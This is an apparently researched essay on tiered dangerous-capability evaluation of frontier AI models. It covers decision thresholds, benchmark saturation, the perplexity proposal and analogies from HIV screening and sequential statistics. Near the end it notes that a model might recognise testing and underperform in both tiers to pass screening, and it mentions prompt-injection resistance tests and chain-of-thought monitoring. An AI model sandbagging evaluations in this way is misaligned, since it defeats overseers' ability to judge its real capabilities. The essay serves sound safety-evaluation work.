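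The developer can allow for this by including its doubts about the screen in p. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that the screen worked, in which case p is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the screen failed badly, in which case p is 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, which is inside the testing zone. The test is then worth about 0.22, even though the most likely value of p, 0.1%, is far outside the zone. A low score from an unreliable screen therefore does not justify skipping a deep assessment.

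This works only for faults that the developer has thought of. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Value of Information: Four Examples* points out that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", in which the decision-maker's model is complete and unbiased. If researchers overlook a way a screen can fail, they will leave it out of their average, and the formula cannot correct for the omission. This is a good reason to examine some models that seem far outside the zone.

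The test's accuracy is also uncertain. The primer warns that a test may be less sensitive to a disease in its early stages, when there are fewer signs of it. Similarly, a model just over the capability threshold could be harder to detect than one far beyond it. If sensitivity fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for such models, the test's value at p = 5% would drop from 0.665 to 0.285. The test would still be worth running if it took few resources, but evaluators could rely much less on an unflagged result.

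L is harder to estimate than C, and most of the loss may fall on people outside the company. If a developer counts only a fifth of the 19 units of loss, its decision threshold rises from 5% to about 21%, and it will leave safeguards off models that should have them. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) notes that the original medical model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values, and that the model often does not apply to diseases that doctors define by the outcomes treatment is meant to affect.

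Capability thresholds have a similar problem, since developers define them by what people could do with a model's help. Harm may also increase gradually with capability, so a model just over the threshold may be only slightly more dangerous than one just under it. A single value for L doesn't reflect this gradual increase. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing which way a change in the stakes should move testing than for calculating an exact percentage.

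The calculation also counts only the decision whether to add safeguards to the tested model, but a test result can influence other decisions. It can show whether the screen's trigger score is right, improve forecasts of when later models will become dangerous, and help governments decide what to prepare for. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this wider role, in which testing estimates a lower bound on frontier systems' capabilities. It argues that information about future dangerous capabilities has large value and that investment in testing is very small by comparison.

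The same method can include these uses by adding up the gains from every decision a result might improve. Suppose a deep assessment of a model at p = 0.5% could not change that model's release, but would improve the trigger score for the next ten models and save an average of 0.05 units on each. The assessment would be worth 0.5 units, nearly the highest value that the test in the table reaches. The developer could get much of this gain by assessing only a sample of low-scoring models, because what it learns about the screen also applies to the rest. These wider uses therefore justify some testing far from a threshold, but there is still a case for concentrating most testing near one.

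Finally, a test has value only if somebody will act on the result. Suppose the developer will release a model without safeguards unless the test flags it, and even then there is only a 50% chance that the developer will respond. At p = 5%, the test is then worth about 0.33 instead of 0.665. If the developer has already decided to release the model whatever the result, the test is worth nothing for that decision.

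Research on tuberculosis gives some reason to worry that decision-makers will wait for more certainty than they should. By calculation, doctors should treat tuberculosis that a microscope fails to detect once its probability reaches about 2% to 3%. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%, possibly because they mind harm from an unnecessary treatment more than harm from an untreated disease. In the worked example, a flag at p = 5% raises the probability of danger to 30%. Executives who wanted to be 50% sure before delaying a release would ignore the flag, even though, by calculation, they should use safeguards at any probability above 5%.

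A developer can guard against this by deciding how it will respond to each possible result before it runs the test. Safety frameworks are partly an attempt to make those decisions early. Anthropic's former policy went furthest, because it fixed in advance what would happen if a comprehensive assessment left doubt. At OpenAI, the value of a Deep Dive depends more on how the company's leadership responds to bad news shortly before a release.

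## How can anyone tell how far a model is from a threshold?

A developer that tests in tiers needs a rough idea of how far a model is from each capability threshold before it runs the expensive, in-depth tests that might settle the question. Frameworks describe thresholds in words and automated tests produce numbers, so the developer also needs a way to relate test scores to thresholds. It can look at the model's progress since the last in-depth assessment, its scores on proxy tasks, its performance against human experts, its failures on tasks that any dangerous model could do, or trends and forecasts. Each method gives only partial information. In several important cases, developers had not shown that a model had crossed a threshold but added safeguards because they could not rule it out.

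### Thresholds in words, tests in numbers

The middle risk tier for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires that a model give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The framework gives no figure for "meaningful". If 5% of novices would succeed at a task without the model and 8% with it, whether that increase is meaningful presumably depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do. Evaluators have to judge both.

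OpenAI's examples leave only a narrow gap between tiers. In the lowest tier, a model may troubleshoot common failures unprompted and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. In the middle tier, its help resembles a conversation with a subject-matter expert and makes accurate troubleshooting possible. A good score on troubleshooting questions would fit either description. OpenAI calls its cyberattack tiers "measurable thresholds" but defines them with phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets".

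A LessWrong essay, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, argues that the indicators for OpenAI's Critical threshold in AI self-improvement are not measurable. It proposes instead that development halt when an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. A numerical threshold would end much of the argument over wording, but somebody would still have to show that danger begins near two months rather than at two weeks or a year.

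### Reference points above and below

Effective compute measures only how far a model has advanced since the last deep assessment. To work out how far it still is from the threshold, a developer would also have to know how much more effective compute the model assessed then would have needed to reach it. The developer could estimate this only by assuming that the dangerous capability grows with compute in a known way.

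Scores on proxy tasks are closer to the capability itself, but they need reference points. An earlier model that raised no concern in a deep assessment provides a lower reference point. If a new model scores no higher than that one on a range of relevant tasks, it is probably no nearer the threshold. An upper reference point is harder to find because it requires a model that has definitely crossed the threshold. Until one exists, a developer that sets a trigger score of, say, 60% can compare it with the scores of harmless models but has to guess what a dangerous model would score.

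Human experts' scores partly fill this gap. The description of OpenAI's middle tier includes help comparable to an expert's, so an expert's score on the same questions is a natural point at which to suspect danger. The comparison depends on which experts take the test, how long they have and what they may look up. It also measures only how well a model answers questions, while a good adviser must also notice what a beginner has failed to ask. Researchers need to test how well such scores agree with the results of more expensive studies.

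Expert scores are less useful for the highest thresholds. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control describes a model superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects. A model that matches experts on a benchmark could be just below that level or far below it, and no human group can provide a baseline score for that level.

### Why failing a rule-out test tells more than passing it

A rule-out test uses a basic task that almost any dangerous model could do, but many harmless models can do it too. OpenAI acknowledges that passing such a test "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

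Suppose 98% of dangerous models would pass a certain rule-out test, as would 60% of harmless ones. How strong a result is as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs in one group than in the other:

passing: 0.98 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

failing: 0.02 / 0.40 = 1/20

A pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 1.6, while a failure divides them by 20. If the developer began with a 4% probability of danger, a failure would lower it to about 0.2%, which justifies setting the question aside. A pass would raise it to about 6%, so the model would still very likely be harmless.

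Even so, the pass may be enough to justify safeguards. With the costs in the earlier example, the developer should add them at any probability above 5%, so it can be right to add them on weak evidence. This is the reasoning behind treating a model as over a threshold when nobody can rule that out.

Failing a test is strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous only if the testers elicit its capabilities well. If weak prompting made 20% of dangerous models fail instead of 2%, a failure would lower the probability that a model is dangerous only from 4% to about 2%.

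Passing several basic tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. If a procedure has five essential steps and a model gives correct help with each one 80% of the time, it will get all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), assuming its errors are independent. A developer therefore has to test the whole procedure to show danger, although reliable failure at one essential step can be good evidence of safety.

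### What happens when models outgrow a test

As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass the test described above. When 97% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 4% to only 4.04%. Failures become rare, and those that occur are weak evidence of safety. Researchers call such a test saturated. A developer that relies on saturated rule-out tests will be unable to rule out danger in model after model, even if some are far from the threshold.

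As a benchmark saturates, equal gains in ability also produce smaller gains in score. On many benchmarks, scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. On one standard form of the curve, a model that improves in equal steps from a score of 50% would score 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and then 99%. The first step adds 23 points and the last adds about one. With 100 questions, a score near 98% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone, so the developer could not tell whether the model had taken the last step.

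A larger test with reliable marking can still separate models that score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of one type of attack, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model. That gain of less than four percentage points reduced the share of successful attacks by a factor of about 18. OpenAI dropped two older test sets from the same family because recent models had saturated them.

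Replacing a saturated test lets a developer measure further gains in capability again. But the developer has to run the new test on older models before it can plot a trend, and must choose a new trigger score.

### Trends, safety margins and forecasts

A trend helps a developer allow for progress between deep assessments. The clearest example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the length of task AI systems can do was doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported a doubling time of 4.2 months when the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

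If the measure doubles every four months and deep assessments are six months apart, the growth between them is:

2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

The trigger score must therefore be no higher than the threshold divided by 2.8. Otherwise, a model line could be under the trigger at one assessment and over the threshold before the next. The table gives the highest trigger that would still provide a warning in time if a developer set the threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours.

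| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Highest trigger for a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 3 months | 4 times | 10 hours |

The developer could instead test more often. With assessments every three months and a four-month doubling time, growth between assessments would be a factor of about 1.7, and a trigger of nearly 24 hours would be enough.

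These figures allow only for growth. If better elicitation after release might raise the time horizon by 50%, the 14-hour trigger has to drop to about 9.4 hours. If the true value could also be 50% higher than the measured one because of measurement error, the trigger has to drop further, to about 6.3 hours.

METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A trigger of 14 hours is just inside that limit. The two-month threshold proposed on LessWrong is about 330 working hours, so even with a 2.8-fold margin, its trigger would be about 118 hours. METR could not have used its tasks to tell whether a model was close to that trigger.

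The calculation also needs a scale with no upper limit. A benchmark score of 60% cannot grow 2.8 times, so a developer using percentages has to estimate how many points its models gain in six months, and that number shrinks as scores approach 100%. More fundamentally, a steady trend in a proxy does not necessarily mean steady growth in the capability that matters.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a sudden change in how the company's models performed on open mathematics problems. OpenAI had been testing its models on such problems for more than a year. After it moved to a stronger base model, groundbreaking results came one after another. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have given little warning of this change.

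Expert forecasts can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a planned change in training methods. The most useful forecast is the probability that a model will cross the threshold before the next assessment, which can be high enough to matter even when the expected crossing date is far off. If forecasters expect a crossing in a year but see a 10% chance of one within six months, a developer that would add safeguards at 5% should bring its next assessment forward.

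Developers have had some success with warnings of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company saw its models approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025. It announced that it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its testing and working with outside experts. The following month, it treated a released system as High in biology for the first time.

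### How developers settled real cases

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 depended on whether the model could "significantly assist" novices with CBRN weapons. Anthropic found the model clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that in internal testing Opus 4 was also more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Both findings are comparisons with earlier models, so they don't measure how far Opus 4 was from the threshold.

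Anthropic did, however, rule out the need for the next level of protection, so it could place the model below the higher threshold without determining whether the model had crossed the lower one. Anthropic said it would continue its evaluations and might remove or adjust the added protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the lower threshold.

OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can browse the web and operate software. The company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards, although according to the system card it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

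Once safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to settle whether a model needed them, and it becomes more important to know how far the model is from the next threshold. According to Anthropic's 2026 system cards, its models have reached the lower of two chemical and biological thresholds but not the higher one, which covers novel weapons. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged it to be below the higher threshold. The wording of that threshold permits both conclusions, but a reader cannot tell from them how far below it the model was.

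OpenAI took 25 days to go from doubt to a positive finding on Astra. When it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, it also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

By 1 September, it had three further kinds of evidence:

- **A public benchmark.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had contamination concerns, meaning that the model might have met the material in training. A perfect score also gives no indication of how far beyond the test a model's ability extends.
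- **A newer internal benchmark.** OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. Along the way, it found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.
- **Expert-led assessments.** Working against a hardened browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

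The expert-led work is the strongest of the three because evaluators could watch the model carry out much of the dangerous act that the threshold describes, in a contained environment. But the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system in detail, so extending the result to "many" systems still required judgement.

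Evaluators don't have the same opportunity in biology, because no responsible developer would let a novice try to make a real pathogen with a model's help. They have to rely on harmless substitutes and on questions about the procedure, which helps explain why Opus 4's status could remain in doubt while Astra's did not. OpenAI can also now compare later models' scores on its newer benchmark with those of Astra, which it has judged to be over the threshold.

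### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In his November post, Pachocki proposed a shared measure of general capability that developers could use in setting limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens:

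log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69. The table lists the values OpenAI published from tests on its own internal code. The middle column converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming the standard natural logarithms.

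| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that it cannot yet name |

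Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed perplexity "alongside other evaluations" as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. Neither post gives a number for the first limit.

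Perplexity saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. Pachocki points out that GPT-4 largely saturated the tests researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while perplexity has remained informative. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was commenting in a personal capacity, thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computation alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computation more efficiently.

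Pachocki also set out four limits of perplexity. Developers use different data, so their values are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out advances made after the initial training on text, including chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, because any text is partly unpredictable.

Perplexity's omission of later advances is its most serious flaw for dangerous-capability testing. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity values changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. In that period, OpenAI began to treat its systems as High in biology. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have given almost no warning of this. Mowshowitz also reports philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an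 artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

The unknown minimum makes it hard to set a safety margin. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.70. If the lowest possible value is 0.60, the model has closed 37.5% of the gap to the minimum, but if it is 0.40, only about 17%. OpenAI expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum, so a margin that was wide enough for one generation could be too narrow for the next.

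PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because those scores come from the company's private code.

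Even a reliable and comparable score would be a single number for the whole model. A developer could conclude from a sharp fall in perplexity that a new model deserves deep assessment, but not whether to bring in biologists or security specialists.

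## What do two-stage tests in medicine and statistics save, and what do they miss?

Statisticians and doctors used cheap tests to decide where to use expensive ones long before anyone tested AI models this way. A developer can use their methods to work out how much two-stage testing saves and how many dangerous cases the first test is likely to wrongly clear.

### Double sampling

In 1938, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a theory of double sampling, a way to estimate the average of a characteristic that is expensive to measure by first measuring a cheap one. In *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (Neyman, 1952), he calls it the Friedman-Wilcox method. The investigator measures the cheap characteristic in a large first sample, uses the results to sort the sample into groups, and then takes the expensive measurement on a few members of every group.

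Suppose 1,000 households report their income, and 700 turn out to have low incomes and 300 high ones. Interviewers then visit 50 households from each group and find that they spend an average of $100 and $200 a week on food. The plain average of the interviews, $150, is too high because richer households make up half of the interviews but only 30% of the first sample. Weighting each group by its true share gives a better estimate:

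0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $200 = $130

If every interview costs the same, the most accurate estimate comes from dividing the interviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the spread of values within it. Larger or more varied groups get more interviews, but every group gets some. Tiered testing of AI models does not follow this rule, because models that the screen clears get no deep assessment. This is a sensible way to find dangerous models, but it does not estimate how many there are.

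Factory inspection is a closer precedent. P. Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes a scheme, also called double sampling, that Dodge and Romig developed in 1929. An inspector tests a first sample from every batch and takes a second only if the first is inconclusive. Clearly good and clearly bad batches need no more testing, much like patients outside Pauker and Kassirer's testing zone.

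### Sequential testing

Abraham Wald took this idea further during the Second World War, when he was working on tests of military equipment. In the method he set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), the investigator looks at each result as it arrives and then decides whether to continue. The decision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the model were dangerous than if it were harmless. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a missed case, testing continues as long as:

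β / (1 − α) < likelihood ratio < (1 − β) / α

Suppose a dangerous model would pass 80% of a set of tasks and a harmless one 40%. Each pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2 (0.8/0.4), and each failure divides it by 3 (0.2/0.6). A developer that accepts a 5% chance of either error keeps testing until the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. It would flag a model that starts with five straight passes, which bring the ratio to 32, and clear one that starts with three straight failures, which bring it to 1/27.

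Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated how many observations the test saves over one of fixed length, for an idealised stream of noisy measurements. The saving averages 51% when both error rates are 5%, and 58% when both are 1%.

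The saving can almost disappear when the two error rates are very small and very unequal. This matters for a developer that fears missed cases much more than false alarms. By Doerks and colleagues' formulas, a developer that accepts 20% false alarms but only 0.1% missed cases would save about 79% of the observations on a dangerous model but only 35% on a harmless one. Most models are harmless, so the developer's average saving would be close to 35%.

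Wald's method saves observations without raising the error rates, because testing stops early only when the evidence already meets the standard. Tiered testing doesn't guarantee that the evidence will meet the standard, because testing ends for any model the screen doesn't flag, however weak the screen's evidence is.

Sequential testing also needs results that arrive quickly. Armitage gives the example of a social policy whose effects take five years to appear. A developer could stop a benchmark early, and perhaps a red-teaming exercise, but an eight-week laboratory trial produces much of its evidence near the end.

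### HIV testing

Laboratories in the United States follow a testing sequence that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Association of Public Health Laboratories published in 2014 in *Laboratory testing for the diagnosis of HIV infection*. The first test checks for antibodies to the virus and for one of its proteins. If a blood sample reacts, the laboratory runs a second antibody test, and if that result is negative or unclear, it tests for the virus's genetic material. A sample that does not react to the first test is normally not tested further.

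A national HIV survey in Nigeria shows how much work such a sequence can save. Patel, Ikpe and colleagues (2022) report in *Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* that staff gave 204,930 people a rapid first test and only 5,103 (2.5%) needed a second. When the first two tests disagreed, a third decided the result. In all, 2,958 people were diagnosed with HIV, and laboratories confirmed 2,800 of those diagnoses.

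The first test had a specificity of 98.9%, but so few people in the survey had HIV that only about 55% of those who tested positive were infected. After the full sequence, the figure was about 95%. The later tests removed most of the false positives but could not detect infections that the first test had missed, so the sequence could never be more sensitive than its first test. The programmes that Patel and colleagues describe require rapid tests to have a sensitivity of at least 99%.

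### What tiering saves and misses in 20 cases

Suppose a developer has 20 model-domain pairs to test, each made up of one model and one risk domain. Two of them are truly over a capability threshold. A screen uses 1 unit of resources and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. A deep assessment uses 50 units and has a sensitivity of 0.95.

Deep assessment of all 20 pairs would cost 1,000 units and miss an average of 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 dangerous pairs. With tiering, the screen flags 1.8 of the dangerous pairs and 3.6 of the 18 harmless ones, so 5.4 pairs go on to deep assessment:

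cost: 20 × 1 + 5.4 × 50 = 290

missed cases: 2 − (2 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.29

This assumes that the two tests err independently. Tiering then saves 710 units and adds 0.19 missed cases, so it is not worthwhile if preventing a missed case is worth more than 710/0.19, or about 3,700 units, the equivalent of about 75 deep assessments.

The developer can change both figures by raising or lowering the trigger score. The table adds one higher and one lower trigger score, with invented but plausible accuracies.

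| Approach | Screen's sensitivity | Screen's specificity | Deep assessments | Total cost | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher trigger score | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.3 | 135 | 0.67 |
| Original trigger score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.4 | 290 | 0.29 |
| Lower trigger score | 0.98 | 0.50 | 11 | 568 | 0.14 |
| Deep assessment of all | – | – | 20 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

The higher trigger score is best only if the loss from a missed case is less than about 410 units. The original score is best from about 410 to 1,800 units, and the lower score is best from about 1,800 to 11,400. Assessing everything in depth is best only above that. A developer worried about missed cases should therefore usually lower its trigger score before it gives up tiering.

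Suppose each deep assessment costs as much as the $1.9 million laboratory trial. With the original trigger score, tiering is worse than deeply assessing everything if a missed case costs more than about $142 million. If a missed case carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance of $200 billion in damage, which is on the scale OpenAI calls severe harm, its expected cost would be $200 million. The lower trigger score would then be the best of the four options.

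A developer may not have the staff or time for 20 deep assessments. If it could do only five or six and chose the pairs at random, it would find about 0.5 of the two dangerous pairs on average. If it used the screen to choose the same number of pairs, it would find 1.7 on average.

### When both tiers fail on the same models

The figure of 0.29 missed cases holds only if the two tests err independently, and real tests often don't. Pitasi, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of an Alternative Laboratory-Based HIV Diagnostic Testing Algorithm*, ran five first-stage HIV tests on stored blood samples. Each test detected at least 99.4% of 170 established infections but only 31% to 54% of 13 early ones. An overall average would obscure most of these misses, since the best test found 177 of all 183 infections, or 97%.

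The second antibody test gave no clear positive for any of the 13 early infections. Pitasi and colleagues defined early infection partly by that result, so it does not measure how often both tests fail together. But the failures have a biological cause. The body takes weeks to produce enough antibodies for a test to detect, so repeating an antibody test on people whom the first test had cleared would have been a poor way to find these infections. A test for the virus's genetic material can detect an infection before there are enough antibodies.

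In the AI example, the screen misses 10% of dangerous pairs and the deep assessment misses 5%. If the overlap is complete, meaning that the screen misses every pair the deep assessment would miss, the total falls from 0.29 missed cases to 0.20, and only 0.10 of those are due to the screen. Tiering then looks better, because deep assessment of everything would be worthwhile only if a missed case cost at least 7,100 units.

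The overlap also makes the deep assessment a weaker check on the screen. If the screen has cleared a dangerous pair, a deep assessment of that pair will expose the mistake 95% of the time when the errors are independent, but only half the time when they overlap completely. Using the same prompts and tools in both tiers makes such an overlap more likely.

### Why a screen can seem to miss nothing

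If a developer gives deep assessments only to flagged models, the only dangerous models it knows about will be ones the screen flagged, so the screen's sensitivity will appear to be 100% no matter how many dangerous models it has cleared. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes worked out a correction for it in 1983.

HIV research shows how easily people can overlook missed infections. *Measurement of the false positive rate in a screening program* (1988) examined 135,187 young applicants to the US military, 15 of whom had tested positive. Retesting showed that one of the 15 was not infected, a rate of one false positive diagnosis in 135,187 people. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) column reported that the test was "99.9993% accurate". But the researchers had retested only the 15 positive samples, so they could not tell how many infections the test had missed.

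In the Nigerian survey, Patel and colleagues assumed that everyone the test sequence cleared was uninfected. Because infection was rare, this was almost true regardless of the first test's sensitivity. If that test had found only 90% of infections, it would have missed about 310 people, but 99.8% of the nearly 200,000 people it cleared would still have been uninfected. Similarly, when few models are dangerous, a developer can be right about nearly every model it clears and still miss a large share of the dangerous ones.

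The correction requires giving the second test to some of the cases that the first test cleared. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains the method. For each result on the first test, the investigator finds the proportion of patients given the second test who have confirmed disease, then applies it to everyone with the same first result, including those who never had the second test. Neyman's double sampling uses the same weighting.

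Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, far more than a developer would have, in the same proportions as before. The screen flags 90 of the 100 dangerous pairs and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Assume for now that deep assessment is always right, and that the developer uses it on all the flagged pairs and a random fifth of the cleared ones.

| Screen result | Pairs | Deep assessments | Dangerous pairs found | Estimated total |
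|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 270 | 90 | 90 |
| Cleared | 730 | 146 | 2 | 10 |

Without the correction, the screen seems to have caught 90 of 92 dangerous pairs, or 98%. When the developer multiplies the 2 missed pairs by five, the estimate becomes 90 of 100, or 90%, which is the screen's true sensitivity. The 146 extra assessments add 7,300 units, about half of the 14,500 units the developer uses for tiering alone.

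The developer has to choose the cleared pairs at random. If its staff pick those that look suspicious, they may find more of the dangerous pairs, but they can no longer multiply the result by five to estimate how many the screen missed. The developer will also overestimate the screen's sensitivity if deep assessment misses some of the same dangerous pairs. If it misses half of those the screen clears, the developer will find one instead of two and put the screen's sensitivity at 95%.

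A developer that wanted only to estimate how many pairs are dangerous would check even more of the cleared ones. The cleared pairs make up 73% of all pairs, and Neyman's rule for dividing a sample would give them about 40% of the deep assessments. Tiering gives them none because it is designed to find the dangerous pairs rather than estimate how many there are.

Small samples prove little. If a developer checks n cleared cases and finds no misses, the highest rate of danger still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

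1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 cases, this limit is about 14%. If 14% of the cleared pairs in the example were dangerous, the screen would catch fewer than half of all dangerous pairs. Twenty clean checks therefore cannot rule out a very bad screen. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 clean checks, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Medical programmes can reach such numbers. *HIV point of care diagnosis* describes a pilot in Vietnam in which local health stations sent 755 of the 1,244 samples they had cleared to provincial laboratories, which found no infections. By the same formula, the upper limit on the rate of missed infections is about 0.4%.

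### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A developer with 20 pairs, two of them dangerous, can expect its screen to clear about 15, including 0.2 dangerous ones. Even a perfect deep assessment of all 15 would have an 81% chance of finding no misses, because the screen had made none in that round. The developer would need many rounds of testing to measure the screen's sensitivity, and both the models and the tests would change in the meantime.

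The models are also related, because those from one company often share training data and methods. A weakness in the screen may then affect a whole family of models. In medicine, one person's infection usually doesn't help much in predicting how well the test will work on the next person. Suppose the 20 clean checks cover four families of five models, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. A standard correction divides 20 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about seven independent checks. The limit on the rate of danger rises from 14% to about 36%.

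Even a deep assessment can't show for certain whether a model is dangerous. Pitasi and colleagues had a similar problem. They judged the first-stage HIV tests against the recommended testing sequence itself, so an infection that every test in the sequence missed would have counted as no infection. But HIV researchers can at least look for the virus, while AI evaluators have to infer real-world danger from substitute tasks and small trials. If a trial could easily miss a moderate effect, finding no effect would be weak evidence that the screen was right to clear the model.

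Finally, an AI model, unlike a blood sample, may recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability. If it did so in both tiers, it would pass the screen, and a random deep assessment would seem to confirm that result.

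## Do cheap automated scores predict expert and trial results?

The screen's sensitivity of 0.90 in the 20-pair example was invented. Measuring a real screen's sensitivity requires models that have taken both a cheap test and a more demanding one in the same domain, and few such cases are public. In most of them, the cheap test made the model look more capable than the demanding one did. That error is tolerable because it leads only to an unnecessary deep assessment. A low score from a capable model is far more dangerous, and there is much less research on how often it happens.

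### Biology: one generation of models, tested three ways

The fullest comparison covers the leading models of mid-2025. Researchers tested the models alone on written questions, with novices using them to solve problems at a computer, and with novices using them in a laboratory.

The best of the models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the written Virology Capabilities Test, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Hong and colleagues chose the models for their eight-week laboratory trial because of the models' scores on that test, on ProtocolQA and on a set of DNA-cloning problems.

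People expected those abilities to help novices in the trial. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 40.4% of novices with models and 18.8% of those without would complete the three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles). Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) expected 27% and 12%. The actual figures were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without.

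Other measures from the same trial were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Some benefit is therefore likely, but the data do not exclude a slight disadvantage.

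Zhang and colleagues found that AI models had a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models averaged 22.2%.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is a 4.16-fold improvement in the odds of success. This is equivalent to a ratio of success rates of about 3.4, the measure Hong and colleagues use for their laboratory estimate. Models therefore appear to have helped novices much more on the computer than in the laboratory. Chance could explain part of the gap, because the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' range converts to about 2.4, just inside the upper end of the laboratory range.

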